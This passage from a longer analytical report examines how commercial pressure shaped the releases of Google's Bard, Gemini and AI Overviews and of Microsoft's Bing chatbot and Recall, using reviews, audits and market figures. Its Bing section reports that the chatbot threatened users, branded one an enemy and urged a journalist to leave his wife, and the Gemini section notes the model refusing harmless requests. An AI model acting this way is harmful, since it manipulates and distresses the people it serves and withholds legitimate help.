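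In Google's promotional video for Bard, the chatbot wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years before. On 8 February, Alphabet lost $100bn in market value, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during the day (Coulter and Bensinger, *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, Reuters).

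Checking that answer would have taken a few minutes, so the failure to check it looks more like carelessness in a rush than a decision to skip an expensive test.

Coulter and Bensinger attributed the $100bn fall to a company event that failed to impress and a fear that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, as well as to the error, so the error may account for only part of it. If it accounted for a hundredth, it cost shareholders $1bn, enough to pay for 50 weeks of delay at the invented $20m a week in the release inequality, and Google's managers should have become more careful. But if the fall came from the fear of Microsoft, they had a reason to hurry. They opened Bard to the public on 21 March, as PYMNTS reported, less than six weeks after the fall.

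### The disputed risk evaluation

Shortly before launching Bard, Google asked employees to test it. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation that drew on 18 current and former workers and internal documents, describes their reactions. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its scuba diving advice would probably end in serious injury or death. In February, an employee had posted a message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed it, and many of them agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or plainly wrong.

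Jen Gennai led the responsible innovation group, which checked products against Google's published AI principles. At a meeting in December 2022, she told the group that it might have to compromise so that Google could release products faster. Google scores products' readiness in several categories. She said child safety still had to reach 100%, but a product might launch with 80% or 85% on fairness (Google's term for reducing bias) instead of 99%. This would allow a shortfall of 15 or 20 points instead of 1, which is a substantial change. Without knowing how Google calculated the scores, however, outsiders can't convert them into a rate of biased answers or tell how much worse a product the change would let through.

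In March, two of Gennai's reviewers wrote a risk evaluation that advised against launching Bard. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled it. The New York Times had already reported a more serious allegation from its own sources, that she altered the document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks (Business Insider, *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard*, 2023).

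Gennai said that she had added risks to the reviewers' list and sent it to senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She also told the Times that reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. According to Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, she has defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview, and that the usual review steps were not typical for previews. The anonymous former employee in that story rejected this defence in stronger language.

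Both sides agree that reviewers raised concerns, that Gennai changed what they had written, and that a group of executives then decided to launch. Gennai's reply doesn't really contradict the allegation that she removed the reviewers' recommendation, because removing it would have been a routine correction if reviewers were not supposed to make one. Her reply does contradict the claim that she played down the risks, and only a comparison of the two versions of the document could settle that dispute.

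The preview defence has some force. A chatbot that Google offers to a limited number of people, with warnings, can do less damage than one built into Search, and Google can withdraw it. But Bloomberg's sources said that Google's leaders chose the word "experiment" because they thought the public would then forgive a product's faults. Such a label reduces the company's share of the cost of a failure (k in the release inequality) but does little to protect a diver who follows the chatbot's bad advice. And if previews get a lighter review, a company in a hurry will label many of its products previews.

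### What Bard did once it was out

Employees who tested Bard before its release described the dangerous advice about planes and diving. None of these reports identifies a member of the public who was harmed by following such advice, and Google said it had strengthened the safeguards before launch. The testers' comments are therefore stronger evidence of what Google knew than of the advice Bard gave users after launch.

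Early users found faults in Bard. Fortune (2023) described a test in which researchers prompted it with false narratives. Bard went along with 96 of them, including a claim that only vaccinated people had ever caught Covid, and in 78 of those cases it gave no sign that the claim was disputed. The researchers were trying to get bad answers, so the test shows how easily someone could use Bard to write misinformation, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encountered any. Four months after the launch, Google's head in Britain, Debbie Weinstein, told the BBC that Bard was "not really the place that you go to search for specific information" and advised users to check its answers in a search engine. Fortune (2023) noted that Bard's homepage had a notice about mistakes but didn't include this advice.

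An Associated Press reporter who tried Bard in its first week found it "deliberately tame", in a review carried by Fortune (2023). Bard showed none of the disturbing behaviour that the agency's reporters had seen in a competing chatbot. Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Google told Business Insider that users and commentators had widely recognised the release as cautious.

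The documented harm from the product is thus fairly mild. It consists of false statements, most of them of a kind that every chatbot produced in 2023. The evidence that Google weakened its review process is much stronger. It includes Gennai's own words about the fairness score and a presentation about faster approvals, as well as complaints from unhappy staff. Staff responsible for the safety and ethics of new products told Bloomberg that the company had instructed them not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams working on it.

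The process hadn't been strong to begin with, though. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, apart from those for cloud deals and a few sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. More than a dozen current and former employees dated the decline of Google's ethics work to the departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team together. They left in December 2020 and February 2021, after a dispute about research, well before ChatGPT. (Bloomberg says that Google pushed them out. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that Mitchell had broken its code of conduct.)

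This suggests that in 2021 and 2022 the public was protected mainly by executives' reluctance to launch, and only slightly by reviewers' power to stop them. The executives changed their minds within weeks. Nobody else inside or outside the company had the power to refuse, and the caution of the previous year and a half had very little lasting effect.

The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that Google's risk assessments also shifted focus from how a model might affect users to what risk it posed to the business. If so, the reviewers began counting only the company's share of the harm, as the selfish firm in the release inequality does. This claim comes from one anonymous and evidently angry person, so it deserves less weight than the rest of the evidence.

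The same source described a cause that has little to do with competition. People at Google won promotion more by launching new products than by improving old ones, and a development team could refuse the fairness staff's requests to run tests. A firm without a parent company could easily reward its staff in the same way.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

In April 2023, the same week as Bloomberg's investigation, Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis. Dean, who had overseen Brain, became chief scientist. The merged lab's main task was to build Gemini, the family of models that would replace those behind Bard. According to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, DeepMind had worked for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits. It now became central to Google's main products. Clubic's *Le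 mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* notes that Hassabis also took responsibility for consumer products, which he hadn't worked on before.

It is hard to say whether the merger made Google's releases safer. It put someone who had wanted to develop AI slowly in charge of building the models, and DeepMind's researchers no longer had to compete with Brain for computing power. *Racing to the Precipice* models an AI race in which having fewer teams reduces the danger. With five equal teams that are enemies and have no information about each other, the chance of disaster is 80%, and with four it is 75%. But Brain and DeepMind already had the same owner and were hardly enemies, so the benefit would have been smaller than that. The merger was also meant to help Google catch up, and in the model, when teams know each other's capabilities, a smaller gap makes the leader less careful.

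The merger is a poor test of how ownership affected DeepMind, because the lab lost much of its remaining independence just as competition was rising sharply. DeepMind had no mass-market chatbot before the merger and was responsible for one afterwards, but either the merger or ChatGPT could explain the change.

### Gemini's pictures of people

On 8 February 2024, Google replaced Bard with an app called Gemini (Liedtke, 2024). Users soon posted images generated by the app that showed German soldiers of the Second World War as Black or Asian. Two weeks after the launch, Google stopped the app from generating images of people.

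Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Google began to restore it in August, about six months later.

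The episode does not fit well with the former employee's claim that Google had stopped caring about bias. Image generators tend to show white people unless told otherwise, and Google had tried to correct this but did so too crudely. A few dozen historical prompts would have exposed the problem. Perhaps nobody had time to try them, or the people who would have thought of them worked in another department, as the former employee's description of the fairness staff suggests. Haste could explain either, but engineers also forget to test things when they have plenty of time.

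The harm was mostly offence and embarrassment, and Google could undo the launch, though this meant going six months without the feature. Releasing early and fixing things later ought to work this way when failures are visible and reversible. But this is no reason to think the approach is safe for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because the damage might be done before anyone publicly reported a problem.

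### What changed in November 2022

Google sped up in response to a rival's product, OpenAI's ChatGPT. Alphabet's ownership of Google can't by itself explain the change, because Alphabet owned Google throughout. OpenAI had no search business to protect and launched first, so during 2021 and 2022 having a profitable parent seems to have made Google slower to release a chatbot than a lab without such a parent.

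ChatGPT could have changed Google's mind in two ways, however. It showed that people would use a chatbot even though it made things up, which Google could have learned from a product that didn't threaten its business. It also threatened to take searches away from Google. Hassabis's account of researchers who underestimated their own systems supports the first explanation. The timing of Google's announcements supports the second, because Google would have had no need to present a chatbot the day before Microsoft did if it had only learned that chatbots were popular. Both probably mattered, with the threat to Search accounting for more of the hurry.

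Pichai has rejected the idea that Google was simply racing. He wrote that the race to build AI responsibly mattered more, according to PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not a Race’ as Microsoft Launches Upgrades*. In 2024 he told an interviewer that there was "some trade-off" between speed and responsibility, and that Google might have to slow some future launches (Business Insider, 2024).

Google's conduct fits the argument that an incumbent holds back until a credible rival appears and then hurries. The argument also implies that Google would have sped up more than labs with no existing profits to protect, but Google's conduct alone cannot show that.

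### Hassabis on the commercial race

In the interview with Abram, from early April 2026, Hassabis said he would have left AI in the lab longer if it had been up to him. He would have liked scientists to build AGI together in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, even if it took a decade or two more. In the meantime, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could have helped cure diseases. Instead, he said, ChatGPT drew the industry into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", which rivalry between the United States and China made worse.

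Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he said this, and Google benefits if others are blamed for the race. But the remark is consistent with what he had sought since 2015, and heads of labs rarely say that their own industry released its product too soon.

He also thinks the early release did some good, because the public now gets AI perhaps three to six months after the labs have it and can adjust gradually. He says no amount of internal testing can replace millions of people trying a system out. If he is right, another month of tests before launch prevents fewer failures than one might hope, which weakens the case for waiting. But users are also harmed by the faults they find, so the argument holds for a chatbot that makes a false claim about a telescope, but not for any fault that can kill people the first time it appears.

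In January 2026 he had gone further and said that commercial pressures were "actually driving the right type of behavior", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). He was referring to business customers, who demand guarantees about safety, security and the handling of sensitive data, and can switch to another supplier if the contract doesn't satisfy them. People who tried Bard for free in 2023 had no such contract and were protected mainly by Google's concern for its reputation.

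Hassabis said in the same interview that Google had no plans to put advertisements in its Gemini assistant and felt no immediate pressure to do so. OpenAI, which has no parent company to fund it, was about to start testing advertisements in ChatGPT.

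## Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the Recall feature, 2022–2025

On 7 February 2023, the day after Google announced Bard, Microsoft presented a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. Within ten days the chatbot had insulted and threatened users, and Microsoft had limited the length of its conversations. In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that keeps a searchable record of what appears on a user's screen. This time Microsoft gave in to critics before the general release and spent most of a year fixing the feature. Satya Nadella was chief executive throughout and the company's ownership didn't change, so a change of leader or owner can't explain why Microsoft handled the two products so differently.

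### Why Bing could afford to be early

On the day of the Bing launch, Phil Ockenden, Microsoft's finance chief for Windows and search, told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was a $2bn revenue opportunity (transcript of *New AI-powered Bing and Edge Conference Call*, 2023). Advertisers had spent over $500bn online in 2022, about 40% of it on search, so the search market was worth roughly $200bn a year. One percentage point of that market is about $38m a week.

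Bing had just over 3% of searches and Google almost 93%, according to StatCounter figures in Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions*. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors that being a smaller player "does allow us to continue to innovate at a great pace", experimenting and learning with users. In Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, Nadella said that Google made more money on Windows than all of Microsoft did, and that he had "never, ever felt this liberated".

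In Arrow's terms, Microsoft was the newcomer in search, despite being one of the world's largest companies. A chatbot that replaced ordinary searches would destroy little of Microsoft's profit but much of Google's. It would also cost Google far more to run. An analyst on the call mentioned a cost of a couple of cents per chatbot query and a world total of 10 billion searches a day. At 2 cents each, answering every search this way would cost $200m a day, with Google paying about $186m and Bing about $6m.

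Bing also had less trust to lose than Google's search engine. Google's executives had worried that a chatbot's mistakes would put people off a search engine that almost everyone used. Microsoft's most valuable customers were businesses that paid for Office and cloud computing, and they were unlikely to cancel Office because Bing's chatbot gave a journalist rude replies. So v, the gain from each week of being early, was large for Microsoft, while its share of the losses from a failure was small.

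This is commercial pressure from a parent company's existing business, but Microsoft hurried because it had so little search revenue, whereas critics of Google describe pressure to defend search revenue.

### The safety board and the test in India

The model behind the new Bing came from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models, and Microsoft described the procedure in a document for the British government's 2023 AI summit. The companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. Staff then prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. After the joint review, Microsoft reviewed the finished product separately.

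The document dates the joint procedure to 2021 and says that GPT-4, the model family Bing used, went through it. It doesn't mention that Microsoft had already tried an early version on the public in India.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 New York Times report, reprinted by NZ Herald, that he had been told Microsoft tested the model in Bing in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. He also said the companies' safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

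Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied Kokotajlo's claim. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this disputed claim was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, which was a fair reason for doubt at the time. But Microsoft later confirmed to the New York Times that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it.

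Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, gave the same account under oath in 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, but she said the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

GPT-4 was of little use as a weapon and the test was small, so the missed review probably put few people in danger. But the companies had set up the board to review models before the public used them, and Microsoft skipped that review for one of the first models for which it mattered. If Kokotajlo is right about what followed, the board also imposed no consequences for the breach, which would have taught both companies that a product team could ignore the board.

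OpenAI's own leadership may not have treated the safety board with much more respect than Microsoft did. In the same court case, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a later model to skip the board, and that she didn't believe this was true (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the suit concerned OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict didn't settle who was right about the board.

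### "You are irrelevant and doomed"

On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not verify the replies Gupta posted, but found them similar to those users of the new Bing received the following February. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new chatbot.

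Gupta posted his complaint a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the GPT-4 test was already running by then, the race that ChatGPT set off can't be the reason Microsoft skipped the review. But Sydney may have been using an older model at the time, so the complaint doesn't establish that the test had begun. Microsoft later seemed to confirm to Futurism that it had tested the chatbot before launch, but it didn't say which model it had used.

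Before February, OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to go slowly with the unfinished model and said that reducing the "inaccurate or bizarre" replies might take time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. OpenAI had its own interest in a delay, which would have left ChatGPT with less competition. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* reports that some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing.

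The February launch was a limited preview, which Microsoft planned to open to millions of people over the following weeks. Microsoft had tested the chatbot with people who tried to break it and people who used it normally, but users still got it to behave badly within days. In *AI #1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples. The chatbot told one user that it didn't care whether they lived or died, because they didn't matter to it. In another conversation, it described a person who had found a way to manipulate it as an enemy, then called the user an enemy too. It also told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose's article appeared on 16 February, according to Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*.

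Long conversations were the main problem. A language model produces each reply by continuing the text of the conversation so far, so one hostile or romantic exchange makes the next more likely. On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns, after which the user had to start again. This crude limit was effective, but it made the product worse. According to a Verge report copied by Techyes, it took months of work before people could have long conversations with Bing again.

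The known harm is mostly distress and some false answers. A lonely or suicidal person could have been hurt much more than Roose was, but none of these reports identifies anyone who was seriously hurt. As with Bard, the evidence that review was weakened is stronger than the evidence of harm.

### What Microsoft got for it

In April 2023, Nadella said Bing had passed 100 million daily users and daily installations of its mobile app had quadrupled since the launch, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Points to a 'Generational Shift' In Web Search Triggered By OpenAI*. By July, people had held more than a billion chats with Bing, Search Engine Journal reported.

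Bing's market share rose only slightly after the chatbot's launch. StatCounter put it at about 3.4% at the end of 2023, roughly a third of a percentage point higher than at launch, and at around 4% in 2025. If advertising revenue rose in proportion to searches, a third of a point was worth about $700m a year. Some of that would probably have come without a chatbot, because Bing was already gaining share before the launch.

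The launch may still have made commercial sense. A 5% chance of taking ten points of search share from Google would have been worth an expected $1bn a year, and Microsoft lost little by trying. But the result is some evidence against the belief that a firm must release AI early or lose the market, because Microsoft released its Bing chatbot to the public six weeks before Google released Bard and gained almost nothing lasting from it.

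### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a main selling point of a new line of laptops due on 18 June. The feature took a screenshot every few seconds, extracted the text and stored everything on the laptop, so that users could later search for a web page or message they only partly remembered. Microsoft planned to turn Recall on by default and stressed that the screenshots never left the laptop.

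Security researchers who ran early versions soon found problems. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, showed that Recall kept the extracted text in an ordinary database that malicious software could read and copy while the user was logged in. Alexander Hagenah published a small program, TotalRecall, that collected the contents automatically. Windows encrypted the disk, which protects a laptop stolen while switched off but does not stop a program already running on it. With Recall, someone who broke into a computer could take not only its files but also months of private messages, bank balances and any password that had appeared on the screen.

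Microsoft backed down in two steps. On 7 June it said that Recall would be off by default and that opening it would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check. On 13 June it removed Recall from the laptops' launch and said that volunteers in its Windows testing programme would get it first. The laptops still went on sale on time.

In September Microsoft described a deeper redesign. Recall now encrypted the pictures and their text, and the laptop's security chip held the keys. It decrypted them only in an isolated part of memory, after the user had signed in. A filter was designed to leave out passwords and card numbers, and users could uninstall the feature. Volunteers began testing Recall in November, and Microsoft released it generally on 25 April 2025, 44 weeks after the original release date.

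The redesign did little for people who appear on someone else's screen. Recall may save a private message in the recipient's archive without the sender knowing. In May 2025 the makers of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, responded by blocking screenshots of the app on Windows by default. Microsoft had fixed the risks its customers complained about but left others to deal with most of the harm to people who don't use Recall.

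### Why Microsoft stopped one launch and not the other

The kind of harm explains some of the difference. Microsoft ran Bing's chatbot on its own servers and could change its behaviour for everyone in an afternoon, and a user it insulted could close the window. Recall kept an archive of the user's screen, which nobody could take back once it was stolen. Recall's fault was also easier to demonstrate, because anyone with the right files could open the database, whereas Bing's defenders could say that journalists had provoked the chatbot.

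Microsoft's business customers had much more at stake with Recall. Windows runs on the computers of banks, hospitals and government departments, whose security staff were bound to object to a searchable record of confidential work. In the final design, Recall is therefore unavailable by default on computers that an organisation manages. These customers buy Microsoft 365 and Azure, which now bring in about two-thirds of Microsoft's revenue. In the release inequality, these customers raised k, the firm's share of the loss from a failure.

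The criticism also came at a bad time for Microsoft. In April 2024, a US government review board had concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate, after Chinese hackers broke into officials' email accounts. Nadella told staff in early May to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. Less than three weeks later, Microsoft announced Recall, which put other priorities ahead of security. On 13 June, the day Microsoft postponed Recall, its president, Brad Smith, was answering questions in Congress about the hack. Bing also faced harsh press coverage, but only after its release, when withdrawing it would have been more embarrassing than postponing a launch.

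Finally, no large competitor was about to launch anything like Recall. Once Microsoft had separated the feature from the laptops, it could delay Recall by 44 weeks with little commercial harm. The same delay would have pushed the new Bing's launch to December 2023, long after Bard's.

The two launches differed in four ways, and two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. Business customers probably mattered most in the decision to postpone Recall, since they could take their money elsewhere. Microsoft also had little to lose by waiting, because Recall had no rival.

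It didn't make Microsoft careful in the first place, however. The company had designed Recall, approved it and set a release date without any competitor forcing its hand, and it changed course only because outsiders objected. The likeliest source of the hurry was the laptop launch, which Microsoft and several manufacturers had fixed for June. Here, then, is a case where a parent company's product calendar seems to have pushed an AI feature forward with no rival launch to explain it. (Bad engineering may account for part of it too. A team with unlimited time can still put a database in the wrong place.)

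### Learning by releasing

Microsoft defended the Bing launch on principle. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, one of its vice presidents, said that February. "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him and argues instead that products should stay in the lab until they are fully tested and safe.

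A simple calculation supports Mehdi's point, which Hassabis later made too. Suppose a chatbot produces a certain kind of threat once in 10,000 conversations. Testers who hold 1,000 conversations have about a 10% chance of seeing it, and with 30,000 conversations the chance is 95%. Few companies can pay for that much testing by hand, and paid testers may not behave like the public, so a chatbot that was "fully tested" in the lab would still surprise people. But a preview with 30,000 conversations doesn't require admitting millions of people, so the calculation doesn't justify a release that large. Even the smaller preview would expose about three users to the threat.

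Early release is useful only if the company acts on what it learns, and the Bing case reflects badly on Microsoft. The company had already tested a chatbot on the public in India, and Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that users there had complained of similar behaviour in November. Microsoft launched 76 days after Gupta's post, and then discovered in public that long conversations went wrong. Perhaps nobody with authority read the support forum, but if Kokotajlo's account is correct, reports of the strange behaviour also reached the safety board.

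Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test or its findings at first, although transparency is one of the company's own AI principles. Semafor also acknowledged that Microsoft had historically been a leader in AI safety and ethics. Users who accept the risks of an experiment should at least know that it is one, and that an earlier group reported threats.

The public and other companies learned more from the February launch than from the Indian test because everyone could see the launch. When Google opened access to Bard six weeks later, the chatbot was deliberately tame, perhaps partly because of Bing's troubles. Such lessons are a benefit of early release that Microsoft's critics tend to leave out.

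Recall suggests that outside researchers can find some of the faults a public release would expose, with less risk to users. A handful of researchers found its worst flaws in about two weeks, before any customer had bought one of the new laptops. This approach works best for faults that an expert can find by inspecting the software, and less well for a chatbot whose worst behaviour appears only after an hour of conversation. But expert inspection could catch many of the faults that companies say only the public can find. Microsoft could have invited the researchers in before it set a release date.

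## AI Overviews in Google Search, 2024–2026

On 14 May 2024, Google began adding AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, to its search results, starting in the United States. Google had kept Bard on a separate website, but it put AI Overviews on the pages that carry its search advertising. If the need to protect search revenue makes Google release AI too early, the effect should be easiest to see in AI Overviews.

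### An answer at the top of the page

Google's software first determines whether to show an overview for a query. If so, the search engine retrieves relevant pages, a customised Gemini model summarises them, and the summary appears above the ordinary links, with links to its sources. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post of 30 May 2024, the model shows only information that top web results support, so it rarely makes things up the way chatbots do. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

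Unlike chatbot users, who have chosen to ask an AI, people who search Google get an overview without asking for it and may not realise that an AI wrote it. The overview also gives them one answer and a reason to stop reading, whereas a list of links encourages them to compare sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that users clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. That gap might only mean that overviews appear on questions that need no click. But *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a two-week field experiment with 1,000 users in which Agarwal and Sen also found fewer clicks. Xu and colleagues give the reduction as 38% and report no improvement in users' self-reported satisfaction.

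At this scale, even a small error rate can endanger many people. If Google showed 1 billion overviews a day and 1% contained an error that could injure someone who acted on it (both figures are invented), it would show 10 million dangerous answers a day. If one reader in 1,000 acted on the error, 10,000 people a day would be at risk. A separate chatbot with the same error rate and 10 million answers a day would put 100 at risk. Yet someone who read three overviews a day would see such an error only about once a month, and might well not recognise it, so the product can seem reliable to nearly everyone who uses it.

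The 10 million is a gross figure, and nobody can tell whether overviews do net harm without knowing how often ordinary links would have given the same searchers a serious error. If that rate is 0.8%, overviews add 2 million serious errors a day; if it is 1.5%, they prevent 5 million a day.

### Rocks and glue

Liz Reid, the head of Search, planned for AI Overviews to reach hundreds of millions of people within about a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Absurd answers began to circulate within days. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that people who asked how many rocks to eat were advised to eat one a day, and that a pizza recipe listed glue as an ingredient.

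Google said that almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, and that one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. It said the advice about glue came from a discussion forum, and that in a small number of other cases the model had misread a page. It also said that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about depression and smoking during pregnancy.

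A searcher who opens a satirical article can usually tell that it is satire, but the summary repeated the advice without the context that showed it was a joke. Google's rule that overviews must be based on web pages did not prevent this, because the answer about eating rocks was based on one.

Google made more than a dozen changes, including better detection of nonsensical queries, limits on the use of satire and forum posts, and tighter rules for health searches. It also said it had found violations of its content policies, such as harmful or obscene material, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That figure leaves out false answers that don't break a content policy, and it counts each unique query once however many people enter it.

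Before the launch, Google tested the feature on hostile prompts, typical queries and a share of live traffic. It argued, as Microsoft had about Bing, that no test equals having millions of people use a product. Google could have foreseen that forum posts would include jokes, even if it could not have predicted the question about rocks. It changed its systems within about two weeks, so a few more weeks with testers trying to get silly answers would probably have caught the worst errors.

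### Growth, and the Guardian's investigation

The episode barely delayed Google's expansion. Overviews had over 1 billion monthly users by October 2024, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*, more than 2 billion in over 200 countries by mid-2025, and 2.5 billion at the latest count. AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had 75 million daily users in October 2025, Search Engine Journal reported, and passed 1 billion monthly users by July 2026. In October 2026 Pichai told investors that Google was merging overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search into one experience, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*.

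In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of AI Overviews on health. *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm* (Gregory, 2026) reports that Google had given false information about liver function tests, which experts called "dangerous" and "alarming". A patient who misreads such a test may decide not to see a doctor. Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) relays further complaints, including that Google had wrongly listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The cancer charity Eve Appeal noticed that repeating the same search produced a different summary from different sources. The mental health charity Mind said that some answers on psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice".

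Google replied that the vast majority of overviews were factual and that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but it removed some of the summaries within about ten days. The cases show that dangerous answers were reaching the public twenty months after the launch. Because the journalists were looking for bad answers, their examples can't be used to estimate how common such answers were.

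### How often overviews are wrong

Larger audits have measured rates, though each counts something different. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested overviews at the request of the New York Times, and the findings appear in the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, compared overviews with featured snippets, the extracts from a single web page that Google also shows near the top of its results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used health questions with marking schemes by physicians.

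| Audit | Searches | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, in Miami Herald | 4,326 factual questions, October 2025 and again in February 2026 | A wrong answer to the question | 15%, then 9% |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries, March–April 2026 | A claim that the cited pages don't support | 11.0% of 98,020 claims |
| Hu and colleagues | 1,508 baby-care and pregnancy queries, April 2025 | A conflict between the overview and the snippet on the same page | 32% of 322 pairs |
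| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,611 health questions, September 2026 | An error that physicians had warned against in advance | 22.2% of 2,065 overviews |

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions. Google objected that the set contains mistakes and doesn't resemble real searches. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, replies that Gemini models' scores differ by only about three percentage points between SimpleQA and a version Google corrected. That addresses the mistakes, but not whether the questions resemble real searches. The New York Times also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This estimate applies a 9% error rate to 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search gets an overview. If only 13.7% do, as in Xu and colleagues' sample, the figure falls from about 51 million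 to 7 million. Ordinary questions are also probably easier than Oumi's, which would lower it further.

An unsupported claim may still be true. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 11.0% of claims were unsupported, mostly because no cited page mentioned them. Only 2.7% of all claims contradicted a source, and some of the other unsupported claims may have come from social media pages that the researchers couldn't read. The links are still a poor way to check an answer. Webb compared 158 queries before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported by their sources fell from 52% to 38%. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between an overview's accuracy and how well its sources supported it.

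Their result on health is the most worrying of the four. One overview wrongly advised checking a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% applies only to questions where physicians had foreseen a particular mistake, so the rate for all health searches is presumably lower. The questions were also long, with a median of 31 words, although the shorter ones gave similar results. An AI model marked the answers, and it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another. The overviews did much better in emergencies, where 94.9% of 413 recommended care with the right urgency and about 21 did not.

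Google relies partly on warnings to limit the damage, including fine print that advises users to double-check the answers. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* criticised how little prominence Google gives to warnings about medical advice. Only 11% of the baby-care and pregnancy overviews and 7% of the snippets suggested consulting a professional.

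The audits measured how often people were exposed to bad advice, but none traced a patient who came to harm.

### Advertisements around the answers

Soon after the launch, Google said it was preparing to show advertisements in overviews, according to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*. Xu and colleagues found no advertisements inside the 7,583 overviews they collected in spring 2026. Sponsored links appeared elsewhere on 164 of those pages, including 39 where they were above the overview. But half of the queries were about sport and few were about shopping, so overviews may still contain advertisements on the searches that advertisers pay most for.

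AI Mode carries advertisements. In July 2026 PPC Land described text advertisements with links that depend on the conversation, and a pilot called Direct Offers, which Google started in January 2026 with Gap, Chewy and L'Oréal. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in early 2026 that Gemini helped Google sell advertising on "longer, more complex searches that were previously challenging to monetize", according to Search Engine Journal.

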